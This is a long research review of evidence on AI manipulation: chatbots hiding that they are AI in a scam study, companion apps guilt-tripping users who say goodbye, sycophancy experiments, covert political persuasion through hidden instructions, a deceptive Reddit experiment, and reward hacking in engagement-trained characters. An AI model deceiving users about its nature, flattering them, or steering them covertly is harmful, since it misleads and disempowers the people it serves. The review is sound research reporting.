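In a romance-baiting scam, fraudsters message large numbers of strangers, spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance with those who reply, and then persuade them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are trafficking victims. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. In one division of about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on making first contact and building trust, mostly by text message.

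The researchers then tested whether a chatbot could build trust. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked each to text two strangers on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One stranger was a person and the other was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, though the researchers allowed friendship but not romance. The program split its messages into short bursts, added typing errors, waited a few minutes before replying and went offline at night. It could also send a friendly message to restart a chat that had gone quiet.

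On a scale from 1 to 5, the volunteers' average trust was 3.78 for the chatbot and 3.31 for the human. They sent between 70 and 80 percent of their messages to the chatbot. On the last day, each stranger asked them to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent (ten people) did so for the chatbot and 18 percent (four people) for the human.

There are several reasons to be careful with this comparison. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) describes the human texter as an expert in romance scams, but according to Gressel and colleagues, the human texters were people from a university who had received six hours of training and did the texting as part of their normal work. They may have been less attentive than a program that had no other tasks. The requests also differed, because the researchers did not want the volunteers to become suspicious. The human recommended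 a game, whereas the chatbot asked for help in trying a productivity app that it claimed to have written, and people may be more willing to do a new friend that kind of favour.

The result on deception is stronger. Greenberg reports that only one volunteer worked out unaided that a texter was an AI. Some others had doubts, but accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" when the chatbot forgot their name. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two texters was a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since scam victims also tend to recognise the warning signs only afterwards.

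A single line in the prompt was enough to make the chatbot hide that it was an AI. The researchers asked Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether they were AIs, using five questions 20 times each, and none ever admitted it. Newer models did somewhat better in a later test that Greenberg describes. Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted being AIs when a user told them that this deception was unethical, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did not. When users only asked whether they were talking to a bot, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never did.

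Romance baiting also shows a weakness in measuring manipulation from transcripts. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 artificial conversations from the early stages of the scam. One filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, had caught 97.6 percent of fake tax demands, but none of the three correctly identified a single romance-baiting conversation. The messages are friendly, and the harm comes from who sends them and what happens later. A judge looking for guilt-tripping or false urgency would probably miss most of these conversations too.

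For now, criminals seem to use models mainly as assistants. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI said their operations used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people, and the main reason they gave was that forced labour was still cheaper.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

A legitimate company can have a motive to make its chatbot hold people's attention. Companion apps offer a simulated friend or partner, and a company that measures engagement will see a user's goodbye as the end of a session. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how several such apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, respond to a goodbye. GPT played the user. After four replies from the companion, it sent a natural farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the companion's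 response.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six types. Some replies played on the fear of missing out by hinting at a benefit for staying, some used guilt by implying that the companion would suffer if the user left, and others pressed the user with questions that seemed to demand an answer. This part of the research measured the companions' propensity to manipulate, since no real person was trying to leave. The replies would be learned manipulation only if the companions had learned them from engagement data, and this part cannot show whether they did that, copied the replies from fiction or followed a script.

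Users do not reliably notice manipulative tactics in chatbot replies, and some like them. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies in eleven situations. One reply in each pair contained a dark pattern, a design feature that steers users towards something they might not otherwise choose. Participants readily spotted sexual role-play, requests for private information and false claims of authority. They often missed flattery and excessive politeness, or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour. Most resisted the tactics they recognised as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or preferred manipulative replies that they found comforting, convenient or entertaining. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but thumbs-up ratings from that group would reward the manipulation.

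### What flattery does to the people who like it

The clearest link between harm and the reward signal comes from experiments on sycophancy. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the person's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to be less affirming.

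People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The researchers found the same pattern, with larger effects on judgement, among 804 people who read a made-up dispute and a single reply. The 2026 version in *Science* adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

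If labellers judge answers as these participants did, training will favour flattery even if every labeller is careful and honest. The sycophantic chatbot said less about the other person in the conflict and their point of view, and a user's rating does not reflect what that other person needed to hear.

The experiment cannot show that the sycophantic answers were wrong in each case. The made-up disputes came from an online forum whose members had judged the narrator to be at fault, but nobody could check who was at fault in the real ones. The comparison chatbot was also more critical, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

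Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. This suggests that criticism accounts for some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, though the two teams asked different questions.

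Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans either had no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The difference was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for people with the neutral chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. The researchers planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so that result needs confirmation.

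In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with 33 percent in an even split. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice. This finding is more directly relevant to training than separate ratings are, because labellers make a similar choice when they pick the better of two answers.

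Flattering advice can still be better than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people facing 30 kinds of decision. The sycophantic advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, though more sycophantic advice did this less well. The researchers think that people learn something from the advice and correct for the average amount of flattery, but not fully for any extra. They also found that market forces were not pushing towards more sycophancy. Even if users like flattery in an experiment, products may not grow steadily more flattering, because companies and customers also care about other things.

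Average effects matter less if models flatter some people more than others. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models the same stories twice, first as a stranger's behaviour and then as the user's own. When the story was the user's, the models withheld between 27.7 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 percent (Llama 3.3) of the criticism they had made of the stranger. Most withheld more when given information about the user's emotions, especially loneliness or distress. They often avoided giving a verdict rather than openly agreeing. Williams and Carroll's therapy chatbot had also learned to treat dependent users differently, but Li and colleagues did not study how the seven models came to do this. A gentle reply to a distressed person may also sometimes be the right one.

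### What researchers may not test

Ethics boards do not let researchers cause serious harm in order to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used invented products and small bonuses, and made participants pass a quiz on the debriefing before they left. The study of hidden aims with GPT-4o excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. Cheng and colleagues steered people towards fairly minor conflicts. Gressel and colleagues screened out volunteers in severe distress, ruled out romance, monitored every chat for signs of harm and ended contact after a week.

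These precautions exclude many of the people and situations that cause the most concern. A lonely widower who has texted the same "woman" for six months could not have taken part in any of these experiments. Rare effects would be hard to detect even without screening. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a random sample of 233 people would have a 79 percent chance of including no such user. The 10,101 people in the Gemini experiments would include about ten, but they would be spread over 27 groups (three conditions in each of nine experiments).

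The experimental averages could therefore greatly understate the real harm to a small minority and overstate the risk to everyone else. Participants had agreed to keep talking, whereas most targets of a scam can ignore the first message. Participants could also assume that a university or research company would not let them come to harm, and they had little to lose by following bad advice. Gressel and colleagues accept that agreeing to install an app shows trust but does not predict how many people would lose money. To estimate those losses, researchers would need to know how many people such chatbots contact, how many keep replying, and how many eventually pay.

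## Field experiments: influence in ordinary use

The persuasion experiments leave out similar steps, since the researchers arranged the conversations and usually chose the subject. Most people who open a chatbot want help with something like an email or a recipe. A chatbot with a political aim would have to wait for its subject to come up, or else force it in. A field experiment measures how much influence gets through under those conditions:

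average effect on all users = share of users reached × average effect on those reached.

Survey experiments set the share at 100 percent and measure only the effect. In ordinary use, both can be small.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the most direct test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited users by emailing nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to use the service for four weeks for tasks such as planning a trip, so that it would feel familiar. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

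The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- 632 people kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

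Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations that touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could then add one or two sentences supporting its side on UBI, at most once per conversation. If no suitable moment came, it was not to mention UBI. A second model checked each mention, and if the chatbot had forced UBI into the last paragraph of a reply, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

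Velez and colleagues chose UBI because it should have been an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, it is relevant to many everyday conversations, and AI companies have a plausible interest in promoting it.

The table shows how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for. The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

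| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same index, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on the index is hard to distinguish from zero. It is statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had committed to in advance, which looked only for movement in the intended direction, but the two-sided confidence interval just touches zero. The researchers detected no effect in seven weekly surveys during the experiment and saw no clear sign that one was building up. The mentions were brief, however, and repetition might still strengthen persuasion in longer conversations.

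### Why so little got through

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers therefore added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had been in at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with these changes, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4 percent of its conversations with the group.

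If the chatbot had no effect on people with whom it never mentioned UBI, the average effect on those it reached was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations.

The researchers' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068, because they divide by 51 percent instead. They count only people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side, which excludes those who saw only neutral or hedged mentions.

Both figures are less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so limited exposure explains only part of the difference. If the chatbot had reached everybody, its effect would have roughly doubled, but one open conversation would still have had about five times the effect.

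The mentions were also short. In a typical conversation where the covert chatbot raised UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who encountered the topic did so in three or four conversations on average, so some may have read as much about UBI as people in the open conversation did. But they read it in short passages, often weeks apart, while trying to do something else.

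Timing biased the comparison somewhat against the covert chatbot, because the survey measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert mention could be weeks old. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject within 24 hours of the survey, the covert effect on those reached was about 0.14 standard deviations, or two fifths of the open effect. This suggests that the covert effect fades over time, although the researchers did not assign people to that group at random.

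The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey after seeing how small the covert effect was, so nobody knows how long the open effect would have lasted. If it had faded to about 40 percent of its initial size within a month, as GPT-4o's effect did in the *Science* experiment, it would also have fallen to about 0.14.

More exposure did not clearly make the chatbot more persuasive either. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third (1.87 against 0.78 per person), but their views moved no further.

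### One point among ten million users

A small effect can still matter if it applies to enough people. For a chatbot with ten million users, one percentage point would be

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 people,

which is enough to decide a close election. But the same multiplication applies to the ends of the interval. At −1.6 points, the chatbot would move 160,000 people away from the side it argued for, and at 3.7 points it would move 370,000 people towards it. The vote question therefore cannot show whether such a campaign would help or backfire, and 100,000 is an illustration rather than a finding. The three-question index is more sensitive and gives some reason to think that the effect is positive, but it doesn't translate into a number of votes.

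The 100,000 would also be split between the two sides, because the chatbot argued against each person's view and so moved supporters and opponents of UBI in opposite directions. A company promoting UBI would gain only from people who did not already support it, about 40 percent of the sample. If the one-point effect also held for this group, the gain would be 40,000. It could be larger, because the covert arguments seemed to move opponents of UBI more than supporters (0.057 standard deviations against 0.022).

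### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies. One open conversation had a large effect on the same population, so their results do not suggest that the surveys measured the wrong thing. The exaggeration comes from assuming that ordinary users have such conversations. How widely this conclusion applies depends on how much the study's design shaped the result.

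The experiment covered only one issue. Velez and colleagues argue that most other issues would have given the chatbot fewer opportunities to influence users. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations on their service and immigration in 0.3 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems and 4.5 percent for everyday questions about money and work. They also expect people's views to be harder to change on more polarised subjects. A company could instead push its users to the left or right across many issues, but outsiders testing the chatbot would then have more chances to detect it.

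The chatbot also made at most one brief mention per conversation. The researchers answer that pushing harder would make the attempt to influence users obvious, as happened when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. Even their cautious version made people slightly more likely to say that the service was biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13). People also said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they did not send measurably fewer messages during the experiment, so the evidence of a commercial penalty so far comes only from survey answers.

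In a side analysis, the researchers took 437 opening messages that had led the covert chatbot to mention UBI, and generated a new reply to each under the open instruction. A preference model scored the covert reply higher in 67 percent of pairs, and in 80 percent of those where the open reply also mentioned UBI. Training on approval would therefore tend to discourage blatant, unsolicited political argument. If a chatbot does start campaigning, the cause is more likely to be its owner's instructions than its users' ratings.

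A third objection is that the researchers only instructed the chatbot to persuade and did not train it to do so. They accept that training could make a chatbot more persuasive, and that feeding it biased sources might also have a larger effect. But the instructed models were already persuasive when people discussed the relevant subject. In a separate online test, a single conversation about UBI moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the service's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could choose. Better training would increase the effect on each person reached, but it would not give the chatbot more chances to persuade.

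An earlier trial on the same service also suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle, because covert persuasion worked, at least for a while, once people were talking about the subject. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. The other half got a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, partly by making people less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks.

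The company that runs a chatbot also has some control over what its users talk about. Velez and colleagues nearly doubled exposure in three weeks with a news story and some suggested topics, neither of which had to mention UBI. Limited exposure therefore hinders a platform's owner less than it hinders an outsider. The extra exposure still produced very little persuasion, but an owner could combine it with longer arguments.

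The paper's experiment tested only political views, which may be a special case. In the laboratory, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that a model could increase donations as well as change opinions. Someone who asks a chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy has raised the subject themselves and is ready to act on the answer. A chatbot can flatter a user on any subject, by praising their poem, their plan or their side of a quarrel. The limit that Velez and colleagues found applies to a persuader with its own agenda. It does little to protect users from learned manipulation, which works with whatever subject they bring up.

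### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a forum on the large discussion site Reddit, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write replies there. They described the results in an unpublished, anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

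For each suitable new post, language models wrote 16 possible replies. Another model then compared them in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers read every comment to check that it was not harmful. They randomly assigned each post to one of three methods:

| Method | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| The models saw only the post | 17% |
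| The models also saw the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed from earlier posts | 18% |
| A model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas wrote the reply | 9% |
| Human members' direct replies, for comparison | 3% |

The draft ranks the personalised replies in the 99th percentile among all regular users and in the 98th among users with a long record of winning deltas.

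These impressive figures are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison with people would have been. The 3 percent includes every direct reply from a human, however careless, whereas the AI accounts posted only the best of 16 attempts. The comparison with experienced users is fairer. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users had since deleted the rest. If unpersuaded users were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rate would look too high. Users also award deltas partly as a courtesy for a good argument, and nobody measured whether their opinions had changed or whether any change lasted.

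The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). People may have given these comments more weight because they seemed to come from personal experience, so the study cannot show how much of their success came from the arguments. Tailoring comments to guesses about users' personal details made no detectable difference, which fits the small benefit from tailoring in the *Science* experiment.

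Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that this unfairness makes the study more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result. The Reddit experiment doesn't contradict the result on UBI, however, because the accounts replied only to people who had asked for counterarguments.

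The draft also reports that no user raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But Reddit said in Research Live's article *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that it had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public. A real campaign would therefore have to deceive the platform as well as its users.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, and neither the members nor the moderators had agreed to take part. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

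404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the prompt for guessing users' characteristics falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. It also reported that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

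The moderators asked the university to block publication. The university first replied that this would be disproportionate because the findings were important and the risks minimal. The lead researcher did receive a formal warning. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish.

Velez and colleagues, by contrast, told participants in advance that they might see persuasive material. The warning may have made participants more suspicious than ordinary users, and so reduced the measured effect. The Zurich researchers avoided this problem only by experimenting on people without their consent.

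### Getting people to listen

Many people who want to persuade the public have no willing audience. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies AI and news at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is much harder. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating arguments with a model costs almost nothing, but the saving is only a quarter to a half, presumably because a campaign still has to pay for attention.

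Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that in one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied to a chatbot's text messages, and between 10 and 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. If everyone who replied moved 10 points towards the candidate, which is a large effect even in the laboratory, the average shift across all targeted voters would still be only 0.17 points.

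In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had three language models write advertisements for a newspaper article and ran the best ones on Meta's platforms in the UK. They tailored the tone or themes of some versions to women, men, young adults or older adults, but these versions did not get significantly more likes, comments or other engagement than a version for everyone. Among older adults, only the style that survey participants thought would suit their peers significantly reduced engagement.

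The advertising test measured persuasion imperfectly, because Meta's algorithm chose which people within each group saw an advertisement, and because people can engage with an advertisement without changing their minds. But an advertiser would face the same algorithm. In a related test, wording meant for a particular group shifted delivery towards that group by up to 8 percent, but it could not overcome the algorithm's prediction that the group would not be interested.

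Besides inattention, distrust can limit a chatbot's influence. Simon points out in an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, that people avoid or discount information from politicians and news media they distrust, and expects them to treat chatbots the same way. This seems likely for a chatbot that openly represents a campaign, but less certain for an assistant that people use every day and regard as neutral. Velez and colleagues accept that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people rely on chatbots more.

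Simon is more worried that careless use of AI by governments, parties and the media will erode trust in these institutions, even if it changes few votes. Trust may have eroded in a similar way on r/changemyview. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not.

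## Records of deployed chatbots

Researchers chose what the chatbot would argue for in the field experiments, but nobody chooses the aim of learned manipulation. Researchers therefore need to look for it in commercial products, where companies reward chatbots for gaining real users' approval or engagement. Some companies have described what they rewarded, and researchers have obtained logs of chatbots' conversations with users. Companies control most of this material and publish little of it, so much of the evidence comes from a few cases.

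### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, and within days people were sharing examples of its flattery. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes one case in which the chatbot appeared to reassure a user who said they had saved a toaster rather than three cows and two cats. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

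Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 27 April that recent updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, to reduce the problem quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May the company explained what had changed in training. ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI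 believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how an extra signal can tip the balance. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

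flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

The totals are equal when the weight w is one third. Training favours the honest answer below that value and the flattering one above it. A small increase in w can therefore produce a large change in behaviour, even if users' tastes stay the same.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it on the strength of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

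The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers. This proxy therefore influenced the product twice, first in training and then in the decision to launch. The expert testers, who were judging something else, did notice the problem.

This is the most direct evidence that rewarding users' approval made a widely used chatbot more sycophantic. Lambert notes that not every company trains on thumbs ratings, but OpenAI says it did. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and in neither of its two accounts did it compare models trained with and without the new signal, so the other changes may have mattered more. For example, OpenAI had seen cases where the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

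The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where people tire of flattery, though it can also reward influence that builds slowly.

### Training characters to hold attention

OpenAI treated approval as one sign of a good assistant, but companies that offer simulated friends and characters often make engagement the goal itself. The companion app Chai was already training its chatbots for engagement in 2023. Chai, Character.ai, Talkie and Replika have each attracted millions of users, yet there is little systematic documentation of how such products develop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one from Meta, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp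 and Messenger.

Meta's team made seven versions of the underlying model before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025. It judged them by two measures over a week:

breadth = average share of periods in which a user engaged at all

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at least once.

Nie and colleagues do not say which behaviour they add up to calculate depth, though either messages sent or time spent would fit the formula. Depth leaves out anyone who never engaged, so it can rise when people leave. If nine users send 10 messages each and a tenth user sends 100, the average is 19. If four of the light users then leave, the average rises 32 percent to 25, although nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall in that case, so it makes sense to report the two together.

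Each new version came out of the same loop:

1. The team filtered users' conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and drew a varied sample. No single character could supply more than 3 percent of it.
2. Trained annotators compared possible replies and picked the more engaging one. They also rewrote poor replies.
3. A preference model learned to predict the annotators' choices. Smaller models learned to predict what users would do, such as answering within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up.
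4. The new chatbot learned to imitate high-scoring replies to recent messages, and reinforcement learning then pushed it further towards replies that the preference model liked.
5. Randomly chosen users got either the new version or the current one for seven days. Once the team deployed a new version, its conversations supplied data for the next round.

Seven of the eight versions tested after the launch increased both breadth and depth compared with the version before. The largest increases were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Three of the versions show how uneven progress was:

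| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Version 12 of the chatbot learned to score well on the preference model, a proxy for what people like, in ways that did not please people. On users' conversations, the preference model rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, while successful versions usually scored between 50 and 65 percent. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 percent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning and aims for about 60 percent.

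Meta noticed this failure because it hurt engagement, which the company wanted. A version that kept people talking by flattering them or making them feel guilty about leaving would have passed the same test. The main checks on replies that Nie and colleagues list cover things like length, emoji, preachiness, needless refusals and obedience to instructions, but not flattery or dependence.

These gains did not necessarily come from manipulation. The characters also became much better at playing the roles users had asked for, with instruction following rising from 59.2 to 84.8 percent over the project. The ability to send pictures, including unprompted ones, contributed too. Nie and colleagues say that model updates do not account for all of the growth in engagement. They also found signals from users' behaviour too noisy to lead the training, so they kept annotators' choices as the main reward.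 They regard the use of behavioural signals in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

Training scored only the next reply in a conversation, so a reply earned no reward for bringing the user back days later. But the weekly trials did count whether people came back, and the team used them to choose between training methods as well as to judge new versions. For example, it switched to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm because that one produced more engagement. This kind of selection led Krueger and colleagues' simple programs to pursue later rewards. It is unknown whether it had a similar effect on Meta's characters, because nobody has published an analysis of their conversations that addresses this question.

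### A week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often things go wrong with another company's chatbot, Claude. It analyses 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Opus also summarized groups of similar conversations so that the researchers could read the summaries instead of the originals.

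The researchers were looking for what they call disempowerment, which takes three forms. A chatbot may distort a person's view of reality, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spies. A person may let the chatbot make moral judgements for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Or they may hand over actions that ought to express their own values, such as writing to an estranged parent. It is rarely clear from a transcript what someone truly values, so the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. The researchers counted it as actual only where the user showed some sign of it, for instance by acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

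| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that this distortion had happened | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in acute crisis | about 0.3% |

The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion in conversations with moderate potential, so the second group is not a subset of the first. The ratio of the second figure to the first, nearly two thirds, is therefore not the share of severe cases that led to actual distortion.

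Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. By the same arithmetic, about 48,000 would contain signs that someone's view had been distorted.

The rate of moderate or severe potential, across all three forms, varied widely by subject. It was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of use. The 8 percent does not measure manipulation, because someone who keeps asking what to text an ex-girlfriend, and sends whatever Claude suggests, could count as handing over their actions even if the suggestions were kind and sensible.

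In the conversations about reality, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed far more often than it invented facts, which was rare. In one group of severe cases, people described ordinary events, such as technical glitches or social media activity, as evidence that someone was persecuting them. Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the suspicions grew over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. In another group of about 50 cases, people adopted elaborate false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of these people expressed no regret.

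The exact percentages deserve some caution. Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one step of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but this is an easy test on a four-step scale, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one step on all but the severe ones. The screening model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

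### Users liked the conversations that could mislead them

Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate collection of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

In cases of actual disempowerment, the share of thumbs-up was well below average where people showed signs of having made judgements or taken actions against their own values, but above average where they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. This is probably because the first two groups often included people who regretted what they had done, while people who have accepted a false belief do not know that anything is wrong, like Carroll and colleagues' Bob after the conspiracy theories have convinced him.

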